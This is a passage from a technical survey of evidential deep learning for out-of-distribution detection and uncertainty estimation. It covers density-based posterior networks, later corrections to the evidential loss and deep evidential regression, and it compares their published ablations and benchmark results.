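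The main ablation by Mohammed and colleagues gives little evidence that the Fisher terms help on their own. Without them, the mixture's epistemic score separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUPR of 90.6%. Adding both Fisher terms lowered this to 75.0%. It rose to 94.9% when they also trained the network to assign high "energy", a learned signal of unfamiliarity, to artificial outliers. They conclude that the Fisher terms help only when such a signal guides the router. However, this ablation did not test the energy training without the Fisher terms, so the improvement could come from the energy training alone.

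## Evidence from the density of the training data

The evidential losses act only on training inputs, so they do not constrain how much evidence a network outputs elsewhere. The 2020 paper *Posterior Network* instead calculates the evidence from a probability density, which measures how concentrated the training examples are around an input. Because a density must integrate to 1, it must be low elsewhere if it is high near the training data, so the evidence should fall towards zero far from the data.

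### Why direct outputs have no limit

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which make the network piecewise linear. It divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. If αₖ = exp(zₖ) and a logit rises by 1 per step, its alpha grows by a factor of about 22,000 in ten steps, even though the input is moving away from all the training data.

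*Posterior Network* tested this with CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on pixel values from 0 to 1. The OOD inputs were SVHN images with pixel values from 0 to 255. Images were scored by their precision S, with CIFAR-10 images as the positive class. A small reverse-KL prior network, trained with random noise as its OOD data, reached an AUPR of 17.8%, while the posterior network reached 100%. If the test used 12,000 CIFAR-10 images and the 26,000 in SVHN's standard test set, 17.8% is the lowest possible value, which means the prior network gave more evidence to practically every out-of-range image than to the CIFAR-10 images.

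### From density to pseudo-counts

A posterior network first passes the input x through an encoder, which turns it into a short list of numbers z. This list is the input's position in a latent space of a few dimensions. For each class k, a normalizing flow then estimates the density q(z | k) of that class's training examples at z. A normalizing flow reshapes a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, with a series of invertible functions. If g maps z back to the simple distribution, whose density is q₀, then

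q(z) = q₀(g(z)) · |det ∂g/∂z|

The determinant accounts for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around z, and it keeps the total probability at 1 whatever weights the flow learns.

The evidence for a class is its number of training examples, Nₖ, times this density. A Bayesian update adds it to a flat prior:

eₖ = Nₖ · q(z | k) and αₖ = 1 + eₖ

These amounts of evidence are called pseudo-counts because they replace the label counts in an ordinary Dirichlet update. They total N, the size of the training set, when summed over all classes and integrated over the latent space. Because this total is fixed, the network can increase the evidence in one region of the latent space only by reducing it elsewhere.

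For example, in a one-dimensional latent space, the 600 training images of class 1 might follow a bell curve centred on 0, while the 400 images of class 2 follow one centred on 4. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of class 1 | 0.399 | 0.054 | almost 0 |
| Density of class 2 | 0.0001 | 0.054 | almost 0 |
| Evidence | (239.4, 0.05) | (32.4, 21.6) | (0, 0) |
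| Output | Dir(240.4, 1.05) | Dir(33.4, 22.6) | Dir(1, 1) |
| Mean for class 1 | 0.996 | 0.596 | 0.5 |
| Vacuity | 0.008 | 0.036 | 1 |

At z = 2, the classes overlap in a ratio of 60 to 40, and the Dirichlet is fairly narrow, with a mean close to the correct one. A network trained with the original evidential loss would have assigned such an input almost no evidence. At z = 10, the output returns to the prior, even though the network was trained without OOD images. Doubling the training set with the encoder and densities fixed would double the evidence at z = 2 and reduce the vacuity to 0.018.

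However, the pseudo-counts aren't literal counts, so evidence of 239 does not mean that 239 training images resemble the input. The pseudo-counts depend on density, which is an amount per unit of volume, and the encoder sets the scale of the latent space. Dividing every latent coordinate by ten multiplies the density by ten in one dimension and by a million in six. *Posterior Network* puts batch normalization after the encoder to stabilise training, which also limits the overall spread of each coordinate, but the encoder can still raise the density by squeezing each class into a tight cluster.

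The encoder and the flows train together on the loss

ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) − λ h(α), with λ = 0.00001

The first part of the loss is the expected cross-entropy, which raises the evidence for the correct class, and the second is an entropy part that rewards a spread-out Dirichlet. The loss is equivalent to the reverse-KL objective of a prior network without OOD data. For an image at z = 2 with label 1, the cross-entropy is 0.523 and the entropy part adds only about 0.00001. Because the entropy part has so little weight, keeping evidence low away from the data depends mainly on the fixed budget.

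### First results

The largest gains came on Sensorless Drive, a table of measurements from electric motors, with two of its 11 classes left out of training. The posterior network detected the missing classes with an AUPR of 88.7%, compared with 50.6% for an ensemble, 40.6% for dropout and 38.1% for a reverse-KL prior network trained with noise. Removing the flows reduced the AUPR to 31.2%, but this drop overstates their contribution because accuracy also fell, from 98.0% to 55.4%. In a fairer ablation, *Posterior Network* fitted the flows to an encoder already trained as a classifier. Accuracy was 98.4% but the AUPR was 71.8%, so training the two parts together seems to help.

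With a VGG16 encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the posterior network separated SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUPR of 77.7%, compared with 53.6% for dropout. A ResNet encoder raised the classification accuracy from 84.9% to 87.9% but lowered the AUPR to 72.3%, so a better classifier does not necessarily provide better features for estimating density.

### One density for all classes

A posterior network needs a separate flow for every class, which is awkward with hundreds of classes. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, used a single density q(z) for the whole training set and a linear layer with a softmax for the class probabilities p̂ₖ:

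eₖ = N_H · q(z) · p̂ₖ

By Bayes' rule, Nₖ · q(z | k) equals N · q(z) · P(k | z), so with N as the budget the two designs would agree if all their densities and class probabilities were exact. In the design with a single density q(z), unlike the one with a density for each class, a poor density estimate distorts the amount of evidence but not its division among the classes. The budget N_H grows with the number of latent dimensions because this helped the density cover larger volumes. The single-density design also handles regression and counts by replacing the Dirichlet with other distributions.

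Charpentier and colleagues also proved that, for almost any input, the evidence approaches zero as the input is scaled up. As in the argument about direct outputs, the encoder eventually becomes linear as the input grows, so z grows without bound. A density with bounded derivatives must then approach zero. The proof assumes that the rows of the encoder's linear map are independent, which rules out features that stay constant.

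The theorem suits measurements that can take any value, but it does not cover an ordinary photograph of an unknown object, whose pixels stay within the usual range. The results for CIFAR-10 classifiers reflect this limitation. The table gives the AUPR in per cent, again with familiar images as the positive group. CelebA consists of photographs of faces.

| Method | SVHN, out-of-range pixels | SVHN | CelebA |
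|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 49.7 | 73.1 | 71.0 |
| Ensemble | 89.2 | 82.5 | 74.2 |
| Posterior network | 92.3 | 79.2 | 75.8 |
| Natural posterior network | 94.9 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Several natural posterior networks | 98.9 | 83.2 | 82.1 |

A single natural posterior network does much better on out-of-range pixels than on normal SVHN images, where it does worse than the ensemble. It scores higher than the ensemble on out-of-range pixels and on CelebA, but the differences are within the variation between runs. Simplifying the density also lowered the AUPR for the left-out classes on Sensorless Drive, from 92.6% with the original design to 79.5%.

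The method in the last row of the table adds up the evidence from several networks, so an input to which none of them assigns any evidence still gets the flat prior. But if the networks share a training set, the sum counts every example once per network, and the total evidence grows as networks are added, even with no new data.

### Feature collapse

Deep generative models that estimate the density of the images themselves can fail to distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN, as *Posterior Network* notes, and estimating a density gets harder as dimensions are added. Both kinds of posterior network therefore estimate the density of a small number of features learned for the classification task.

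This makes the evidence depend on the input only through z. In the example above, any image that the encoder places at z = 0 gets 239 units of evidence for class 1, whatever it shows. Training rewards the encoder for keeping information that separates the known classes from each other, but not information that would separate them from anything else. The encoder can therefore map unfamiliar inputs to the same z as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse, and no density model over z can then separate them.

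Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that a network that classifies shapes would probably miss a change of colour because its latent space need not represent colour. They consider it reasonable in practice for a definition of "unfamiliar" to exclude such changes. That is reasonable for a red square when the training squares were blue, since the answer is still "square", but it is harder to defend for an object that belongs to none of the classes, because then every answer is wrong.

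Shen and colleagues observed feature collapse directly by training a posterior network with a two-dimensional latent space, which they could plot. The density model correctly gave high uncertainty to the empty regions, but the encoder had placed the OOD images among the training images. Two dimensions leave little room to keep inputs apart, so this is a severe case.

### Density against direct outputs

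Shen and colleagues also compared the two ways of producing alphas. Their direct-output network used belief matching, whose loss is equivalent to that of the posterior networks, so the comparison largely isolates the effect of the density. The density clearly helped on artificial two-dimensional data, where both posterior networks could distinguish the region of the training data from the space around it and the direct network could not. Replacing the loss with a simple squared error on the logarithms of the alphas hardly changed these results.

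On photographs the advantage disappeared. The next table gives the AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-10 classifiers with mutual information as the score.

| OOD test set | Direct output | Posterior network | Natural posterior network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97.5 | 94.4 | 17.8 |
| FashionMNIST | 93.6 | 89.8 | 21.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 87.4 | 86.3 | 26.3 |
| Corrupted test images | 98.8 | 96.8 | 14.9 |

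The direct network did best on all four sets, even though nothing in its design limits its evidence. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the posterior network did better on SVHN, at 75.9% against 71.5%, but worse on the other three sets.

The natural posterior network usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than the training classes. With differential entropy as the score, its AUROC on SVHN was 67.0%. Differential entropy also reflects how evenly the class probabilities are spread, so the density itself probably ranked these images as more familiar, and the class probabilities partly compensated. This contrasts with the 2021 results, from which Charpentier and colleagues concluded that their method avoids the known failures of density models. They had searched over types of flow and numbers of latent dimensions for each dataset, whereas Shen and colleagues used one radial flow with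 16 dimensions, which may explain much of the difference. The method is risky to use without OOD data to check it on, because it can fail this badly with a plausible configuration.

### Separating the density from the classifier

Two later methods add the density to a classifier in a looser way. In density-aware evidential deep learning, which Yoon and Kim presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, the density of an input's features modifies the evidential output at prediction time. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, object that such methods bring in density ad hoc. They derive their own formula from the expected number of training examples in a small neighbourhood of x:

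eₖ = n · q(x) · p̂ₖ(x)

Here n is the size of the training set. This is the natural posterior network's formula with a different budget, although they did not include that method in their comparison. The main practical change is that the classifier and the density model are trained separately, so any classifier can be used, even a random forest.

For MNIST, they estimated the density of the pixels. For CIFAR-10, they trained a Wide ResNet, a large image classifier, and fitted one bell-shaped distribution per class to its 640 features. They also applied spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer's output can change when its input changes. In a residual network, this can help prevent feature collapse. A residual block outputs x + g(x). If g changes by at most c times the change in its input, with c below 1, then two inputs a distance d apart produce outputs at least (1 − c)d apart.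 This guarantee does not cover layers that shrink the image.

In an ablation on CIFAR-10, removing the density lowered the AUROC against SVHN from 96.9% to 50.1%, which is chance level, but removing the classifier left it at 96.9%. The density model therefore does all the OOD detection, and the Dirichlet only converts its output into a distribution. Removing n did not affect the ranking either, but it pulled the predictions for familiar images almost to the flat prior and raised their Brier score from 0.098 to 0.765. Carlotti and colleagues did not test the network without spectral normalization, so its contribution is unknown.

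They also proved that the Dirichlet narrows around the true class probabilities as n grows, provided that both estimates converge to the truth. It narrows because the method multiplies the evidence by n. In the experiments, they standardised the log-densities to avoid numerical underflow. As a result, an input of average log-density gets about n units of evidence, or 40,000 on CIFAR-10, regardless of how many training images resemble it.

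The main CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior network | 81.7 | 76.9 | 77.6 |
| Density-aware evidential learning | 88.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| MC dropout | 95.3 | 88.3 | 88.0 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 96.1 | 90.7 | 96.3 |
| Density-informed pseudo-counts | 95.0 | 90.0 | 96.6 |

The two older density methods ran on their own network architectures, which were much less accurate, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well they use density. Dropout and the ensemble used the same Wide ResNet design. Density-informed pseudo-counts scored slightly below the ensemble on CIFAR-100 and matched it on SVHN, using one forward pass instead of five. Their class probabilities on SVHN images were also much closer to uniform, with a Brier score of 0.11 against the uniform distribution, compared with 0.42 for the ensemble.

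The ensemble had a clearer lead on a harder scientific dataset. Carlotti and colleagues trained networks to tell galaxies from quasars by their light spectra and used stars as the OOD class. The AUROC was 74.3% for the ensemble, 67.9% for density-informed pseudo-counts, 57.5% for density-aware evidential learning and 53.2% for the posterior network. Stars share many spectral features with the two training classes, and the small training set made the density hard to estimate.

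## Prior weight, output function and penalty: later corrections to the evidential loss

Density methods limit evidence by calculating it separately from the classifier's loss. Other methods still take evidence directly from the network's outputs but correct the original evidential loss. The corrections concern the 1 added to each class's evidence, the function that turns logits into evidence, and the penalty on evidence for wrong classes. In the published ablations, changing the added 1 has the smallest effect.

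### The prior weight

The original method adds 1 to each class's evidence, which sets the prior weight W to K. Chen and colleagues replaced the 1 with an adjustable constant λ = W/K:

αₖ = eₖ + λ and p̄ₖ = (eₖ + λ) / (Σⱼ eⱼ + Kλ)

If W is 0, the predicted probabilities depend only on the proportions of the evidence. The larger W is, the more they depend on the amount of evidence. The table shows the predicted probability of class 1 in a problem with 100 classes, when all the evidence supports that class.

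| Evidence for class 1 | W = 100 (λ = 1) | W = 10 (λ = 0.1) | W = 1 (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Chen and colleagues consider it highly counter-intuitive that, in the original method, 100 units of evidence for one class and none for any other give a probability of only about 0.5. But the same values recur along the diagonals of the table, because multiplying both W and the evidence by ten leaves them unchanged. A network can therefore compensate for a large W by producing more evidence. The prior weight matters only if large outputs are hard to learn or if another part of the loss depends on the absolute size of the alphas.

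Two other parts of the loss do depend on it: the variance of the Dirichlet and the penalty. Chen and colleagues removed them in two steps. R-EDL, which they presented at a conference in 2024, tunes λ and drops the variance. Re-EDL also drops the penalty, which leaves only the squared error of the mean:

Σₖ (yₖ − p̄ₖ)²

They dropped the variance term because it can reach zero only with infinite evidence, so minimizing it encourages overconfidence. But the remaining error term has the same property, because when λ is above 0, p̄ₖ approaches 1 only as the evidence for class k goes to infinity. The variance is also a small part of the loss. With ten classes, λ = 1 and 40 units of evidence for the correct class, it contributes 0.006 of the total of 0.042.

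Re-EDL's loss has a more serious weakness. Like ordinary cross-entropy, it depends only on the mean, so it often leaves the precision S undetermined. For example, with two classes, labels split 60/40 and λ = 0.8, Dir(1.2, 0.8) and Dir(60, 40) have the same mean and the same loss, but the vacuity, now W/S, is 0.8 for the first and 0.016 for the second. The loss constrains S only through the rule that no alpha can be smaller than λ, which means the network must produce a lot of evidence to make a confident prediction.

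### What each change contributed

Chen and colleagues trained five VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 for each combination of settings. They measured OOD detection on six datasets: SVHN, CIFAR-100, traffic signs, faces, places and food. The table gives accuracy and the average AUPR over the six datasets in per cent, with familiar images as the positive class.

| Prior weight | Variance | Penalty | Accuracy | OOD AUPR |
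|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | kept | kept | 88.5 | 82.3 |
| tuned | kept | kept | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| K | dropped | kept | 88.3 | 82.4 |
| K | kept | dropped | 90.2 | 84.5 |
| tuned | dropped | kept (R-EDL) | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| tuned | kept | dropped | 90.3 | 84.5 |
| K | dropped | dropped | 90.2 | 85.1 |
| tuned | dropped | dropped (Re-EDL) | 90.1 | 85.5 |

Dropping the penalty is the most useful single change. Tuning the prior weight adds 1.4 points with the penalty but at most 0.3 without it, which is less than the variation between runs. This fits the scaling argument, since the penalty is one of the terms that make the absolute size of the alphas matter.

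For comparison, I-EDL reached an average AUPR of 82.0%, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 84.5%. The ensemble's accuracy was 92.6%, higher than Re-EDL's. An ensemble of five Re-EDL networks reached an AUPR of 88.4%, so Re-EDL and ensembling complement each other.

Dropping the penalty looks less favourable when judged by the amount of evidence the network assigns. With the original loss, the network gave CIFAR-10 test images 285 units on average and OOD images 29. Without the penalty, the averages rose to 1,172 and 471. A ten-class output with 471 units has a vacuity of 0.02, so by that measure the network appears well informed about images unlike anything in its training set. The AUPR still improved because it depends only on how the images rank. Re-EDL behaves similarly, giving OOD images 302 units on average.

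The penalty also helped in some settings. When Chen and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the test images, R-EDL separated noisy from clean images with an AUPR of 83.0%, compared with 80.2% for Re-EDL and 79.1% for the original method. On few-shot tasks, R-EDL and Re-EDL performed about equally well. With five classes, five examples per class and the highest class probability as the score, their OOD AUPRs were 83.7% and 83.1%, compared with 74.5% for the original method.

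The penalty's weight must be chosen carefully. When it was held at 1 instead of being increased gradually as usual, the original method's accuracy fell to 75.0%, and the accuracy of Re-EDL with the penalty restored fell to 13.1%, close to chance.

### Training inputs with no evidence

Part of the reason for such collapses lies in the output function. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, extended a 2023 analysis by Pandey and Yu of what happens when a training input receives no evidence for any class. The gradient that reaches the logit zₖ is a product of two factors:

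∂L/∂zₖ = (∂L/∂eₖ) · (deₖ/dzₖ)

The second factor depends on the output function:

- ReLU, e = max(0, z): the derivative is 0 for every negative logit.
- Softplus, e = ln(1 + exp(z)): the derivative is the logistic sigmoid σ(z).
- Exponential, e = exp(z): the derivative is exp(z), which equals the evidence itself.

With ReLU, an input whose logits are all negative has zero evidence and provides no gradient, even though its label is known. It starts to provide one only if updates from other training examples change the shared weights enough to make one of its logits positive. With softplus and the exponential, the evidence never reaches zero, but the gradient shrinks along with it. The penalty on wrong classes does not help in either case, because its gradient is also multiplied by the derivative of the output function.

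The next table shows the size of the gradient on the correct class's logit when all ten classes have equal logits. The evidential columns use the marginal-likelihood loss, ln S − ln α_y.

| Every logit | Softmax | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| −2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| −5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 1.00 |
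| −10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 1.00 |

The remedy in the last column is an extra loss term for the correct class y:

−(K / S) · z_y if z_y is negative, and 0 otherwise

Vacuity, K/S, weights this term. Vacuity is close to 1 when there is little evidence, so the term pushes the correct class's logit upwards at nearly full strength. The push weakens as evidence accumulates and stops once the logit is positive.

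Pandey and colleagues also proved that the exponential gives a larger gradient than softplus when all logits are negative. The gradient is larger by a factor of 1 + exp(z), which is at most 2 and, as the table shows, almost exactly 1 for very negative logits, where the problem is worst. The exponential has a clearer advantage when the network is confidently wrong. If a wrong class has 1,000 units of evidence and the other nine classes have none, the gradient on that class's logit is 0.99 with the exponential but only 0.001 with softplus. Because the exponential can produce extremely large outputs, Pandey and colleagues proposed a compromise that equals exp(z) for negative logits and z + 1 for positive ones.

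In a demonstration, they trained a LeNet with ReLU outputs on four MNIST digits. The network soon produced no evidence for two of the digits, and accuracy stayed at 50% for all 100 iterations, while an ordinary softmax network learned all four. The larger experiments used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and transformers for Tiny-ImageNet and for few-shot learning with 100 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

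| Task | ReLU | Softplus | Softplus with the remedy | Exponential | Exponential with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.5 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 33.1 | 90.3 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 example per class | 1.0 | 38.9 | 46.6 | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 examples per class | 1.0 | 47.9 | 74.1 | 49.1 | 77.0 |

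On the full datasets, replacing ReLU accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the remedy adds less than one point. The remedy helps far more in the few-shot tasks, which have many classes, few examples and a penalty with a weight of 1. In the task with five examples per class, it also raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN images by their highest class probability from 63.3% to 88.2%.

A strong penalty is harmful because it moves training inputs towards zero evidence, where they stop contributing to training. With a penalty weight of 1 on the full CIFAR-100 dataset, the remedy raised accuracy from 34.3% to about 70%, but it also raised the expected calibration error from 1.6% to 26.4%. The error was low without the remedy because the collapsed network's confidence was as low as its accuracy, whereas the network trained with the remedy was right far more often than its probabilities implied.

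The remedy also works against the original method's aim of letting the evidence shrink to zero for inputs that the network cannot classify. It treats the lack of evidence as a failure to learn, whereas Sensoy and colleagues saw it as a correct expression of uncertainty. The remedy's approach makes sense when the labels are clean and the network could still learn them, but less so when the input is ambiguous.

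Pandey and colleagues prefer the exponential output function on theoretical grounds, but Chen and colleagues found softplus better for OOD detection, with an average AUPR of 85.5% against 82.4% for the exponential and 81.8% for ReLU. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the exponential's rapid growth, which turns moderate differences between logits into near-certainty. Both groups agree that ReLU is a poor choice and that softplus and the exponential give almost the same accuracy with enough data.

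### Bayesian derivations of the penalty

The original penalty leaves out the correct class, so it has no direct Bayesian interpretation. Two methods from May 2026 derive the penalty from Bayes' rule instead, and it then applies to the evidence for every class, including the correct one.

*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* begins with a Dirichlet prior that gives each class W/K. The method raises the likelihood of a label y to a power τ, which makes the label count as τ observations instead of one. Training the network to approximate the result gives the loss

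ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) + (1/τ) · KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(W/K, …, W/K))

When W = K, this is the reverse-KL loss of a prior network trained without OOD data, with τ as the target strength. Its minimum is therefore at a finite amount of evidence, which is τ units for the correct class when the labels are unanimous.

The method also makes the prior weight depend on the total evidence E:

W = (K + C·K·E) / (1 + K·E), with C = 0.5

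With no evidence, W equals K and the output is the flat Dirichlet. As evidence accumulates, W falls steeply towards 0.5. With ten classes, a single unit of evidence reduces W from 10 to 1.4.

During training, the power τ equals 100 divided by a running total of the average precision, but never falls below 1. With ten classes, these formulas bring τ down to 1 within about 43 of the 200 training epochs. The loss is then lowest at one unit of evidence, which gives the correct class a probability of only 0.48 even if every label agrees. The paper reports a calibration error of 4.6% at an accuracy of 90%, which does not fit such low probabilities, so the actual training may have differed from the formulas or stopped well short of the minimum.

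With VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 and the highest class probability as the score, the method detected SVHN with an AUPR of 89.3% and CIFAR-100 with 88.3%. The published figures for R-EDL were 85.0% and 87.7%. A single run of Pandey and Yu's 2023 method gave 90.1% and 85.0%, so the method was not clearly ahead on SVHN.

An ablation on the SVHN task added the components one at a time. Extending the penalty to all classes raised the AUPR from 86.0% to 87.3% but lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 86.8%. Adding the changing τ raised the AUPR to 89.2% and restored the accuracy, and adding the changing prior weight raised the AUPR to 93.6%. However, the same complete method averaged over four points lower across five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so the apparent gain from the prior weight may be mostly luck.

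Tang and colleagues derived a similar loss from variational inference, a technique for approximating a Bayesian posterior with a simpler distribution. They assume a flat Dirichlet prior and treat the label as the class probabilities plus Gaussian noise:

expected squared error + β · KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

This penalty is zero only for the flat Dirichlet, so it stops the evidence for the correct class from growing without limit. Its strength, β, greatly affects the output. For ten classes with unanimous labels, numerical minimisation at β = 0.01 gives about Dir(39, 1, …, 1), in which the correct class has a probability of 0.81. At β = 0.5, the value that Tang and colleagues list for CIFAR-10, it gives about Dir(1.35, 1, …, 1), and the probability is only 0.13. Such outputs may still rank classes and inputs correctly, but one should not take the probabilities literally. Tang and colleagues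 did not report calibration.

They also replaced the last layer of the network. Each class has a learned prototype vector rₖ, and the evidence depends on the cosine of the angle between this vector and the input's features v:

eₖ = softplus(γ · [cos(v, rₖ) − m])

The cosine ignores the length of v, so large feature values alone can no longer give an unfamiliar image a lot of evidence. The cosine cannot exceed 1, which limits the evidence to softplus(γ(1 − m)). But training also sets γ and m, so it can raise this limit.

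The next table adds Re-EDL and the variational method to Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and blood-cell comparison, with AUROC in per cent.

| Training set and OOD test set | Ensemble of 5 | Re-EDL | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 87.3 | 90.9 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Flowers | 84.1 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| Blood cells, colorectal tissue | 44.0 | 57.3 | 72.0 |
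| Blood cells, kidney cells | 59.7 | 59.9 | 76.3 |
| Blood cells, abdominal organs | 51.3 | 52.5 | 77.5 |

The gains are largest on the medical images, which supports the idea that large feature values made the original method fail on them. However, Tang and colleagues published the ablation only for CIFAR-10. On that dataset, the network with neither change had an accuracy of 66.9% and an AUROC of 33.3% on SVHN. The penalty alone raised these to 73.9% and 82.5%, the cosine layer alone to 80.3% and 81.5%, and both together to 92.3% and 93.6%.

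The ablation also shows that a penalty on all classes isn't enough by itself. Re-EDL, which has no penalty, reached 90.1% accuracy and 90.9% on SVHN in the same experiments, well above the variational loss without the cosine layer. Either removing the penalty or extending it to every class can therefore improve on the original, but these results are no reason to prefer extending it.

Both Bayesian derivations also share a limitation with the earlier losses. They update the prior separately for each training input, using only that input's label, so more examples of the same kind do not increase the ideal amount of evidence.

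### Competing accounts of α = e + 1

Chen and colleagues used validation data to tune the constant added to each class's evidence, and chose 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, the constant starts at 1 and falls as evidence grows, towards 0.05 when there are ten classes. Tang and colleagues justify a constant of 1 with a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between the loss on new data and the training loss.

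Their bound increases with the sum of the constants λₖ added to the classes. They require every λₖ to be at least 1, because a Dirichlet with smaller parameters has a density that becomes infinite at the edges of the simplex. Under that condition, the bound is smallest when every λₖ equals 1. This result depends on the condition, because the formula would continue to decrease for smaller values, which the proof does not cover.

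The bound falls with λ because of another assumption, that vacuity never drops below some minimum u_min. This caps the total evidence at

Kλ · (1/u_min − 1)

For ten classes and a minimum vacuity of 0.1, the cap on evidence is 90 units at λ = 1 and 9 units at λ = 0.1. A smaller λ therefore tightens the bound by allowing less evidence, so the tighter bound gives little indication of whether the predictions improve. The bound also doesn't show how λ affects the training loss, the other component of the error on new data.

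When Chen and colleagues varied the prior weight λ from 0.02 to 1.3 on CIFAR-10, the average OOD AUPR changed by nearly two points, and 1 was usually not the best setting. They have no theory that predicts the best value for a new task.

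## Evidential and prior networks for regression

A regression network predicts a number instead of a class, such as the distance to the object at each pixel of a photograph. It can estimate data uncertainty by outputting the mean μ and variance σ² of a Gaussian and minimising the negative log-likelihood of the true value y under that Gaussian, but the variance represents only this kind of uncertainty. To add epistemic uncertainty, evidential and prior networks output a second-order distribution over μ and σ², which has the same role as the Dirichlet in classification.

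### Four outputs for one prediction

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, chose the normal-inverse-gamma distribution. For each input, the network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β) and μ | σ² ~ N(γ, σ²/ν)

The last layer keeps ν and β above 0 and α above 1. In this section α and β are single numbers, unrelated to the concentration parameters and target strength of the earlier sections. One can read ν as the number of imaginary observations behind the estimate of the mean, and 2α as the number behind the estimate of the variance. The prediction and its uncertainties are

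prediction: E[μ] = γ

data uncertainty: E[σ²] = β / (α − 1)

epistemic uncertainty: Var[μ] = β / [ν(α − 1)]

The epistemic variance is the data variance divided by ν, just as averaging ν noisy measurements divides their variance by ν. For example, the outputs γ = 10, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8 give a prediction of 10 with a data variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 1.

Averaging the Gaussian over all values of μ and σ² gives a Student-t distribution, which resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails:

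p(y) = St(y; γ, β(1 + ν)/(να), 2α)

The three arguments after the semicolon are the centre, the squared width and the degrees of freedom. In the example they are 10, 3.33 and 6. The variance is 5, which is the sum of the two uncertainties. The main part of the loss is the negative logarithm of this density at the true value y. For y = 12, this part is 2.20.

Amini and colleagues also wanted to remove evidence from wrong predictions, as Sensoy and colleagues had done for classes. They could not reuse the same penalty because the KL divergence to a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. Replacing zero with a small amount of evidence made the results extremely sensitive to that amount. There is also no way to exempt the correct answer from the penalty, as the classification loss does, when the possible answers form a continuum. They multiplied the error by the total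 evidence instead:

λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α)

With λ = 0.01, the penalty in the example is 0.01 × 2 × 11 = 0.22. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that ν + 2α would better fit the interpretation as imaginary observations.

The 2019 experiments compared this method with dropout and an ensemble of five networks on nine small benchmark datasets. Its negative log-likelihood was the best, or statistically tied for the best, on all nine, and its prediction error was among the best on five. A prediction took about 1 millisecond, compared with 3 to 4 milliseconds for the ensemble. Amini and colleagues then trained a network to estimate depth from more than 27,000 indoor images in the NYU Depth v2 dataset. The calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. The evidential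 network, which had never trained on outdoor images, was also more uncertain about outdoor driving scenes than about indoor ones.

### The same prediction with different uncertainties

The Student-t distribution has three parameters, but the network has four outputs. The outputs β and ν affect the distribution only through the combination

c = β(1 + 1/ν)

because the squared width equals c/α. In the example c is 10, and every pair of β and ν with c = 10 gives exactly the same predictive distribution. The table shows four such pairs, all with γ = 10 and α = 3.

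| ν | β | Data variance | Epistemic variance | Negative log-likelihood at y = 12 | Penalty, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 9.9 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 2.20 | 4.02 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.20 | 0.07 |

Every row has the same likelihood however much data there is, so the data cannot determine how much of the variance is epistemic. Meinert and colleagues raised this identifiability problem and showed that the penalty does not solve it. Whenever the prediction has any error, lowering ν reduces the penalty, so the complete loss keeps falling as ν approaches 0, where all the variance counts as epistemic, regardless of the data.

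In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Bengs and colleagues (2024) proved that this ambiguity exists and that, in classification, training with cross-entropy similarly leaves the precision of the Dirichlet undetermined. A penalty that pulls the output towards a fixed distribution can select one of the equally good solutions, but the choice then reflects the penalty. The benchmark likelihoods could not reveal the problem because they are identical in every row of the table.

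### Why the method still works in practice

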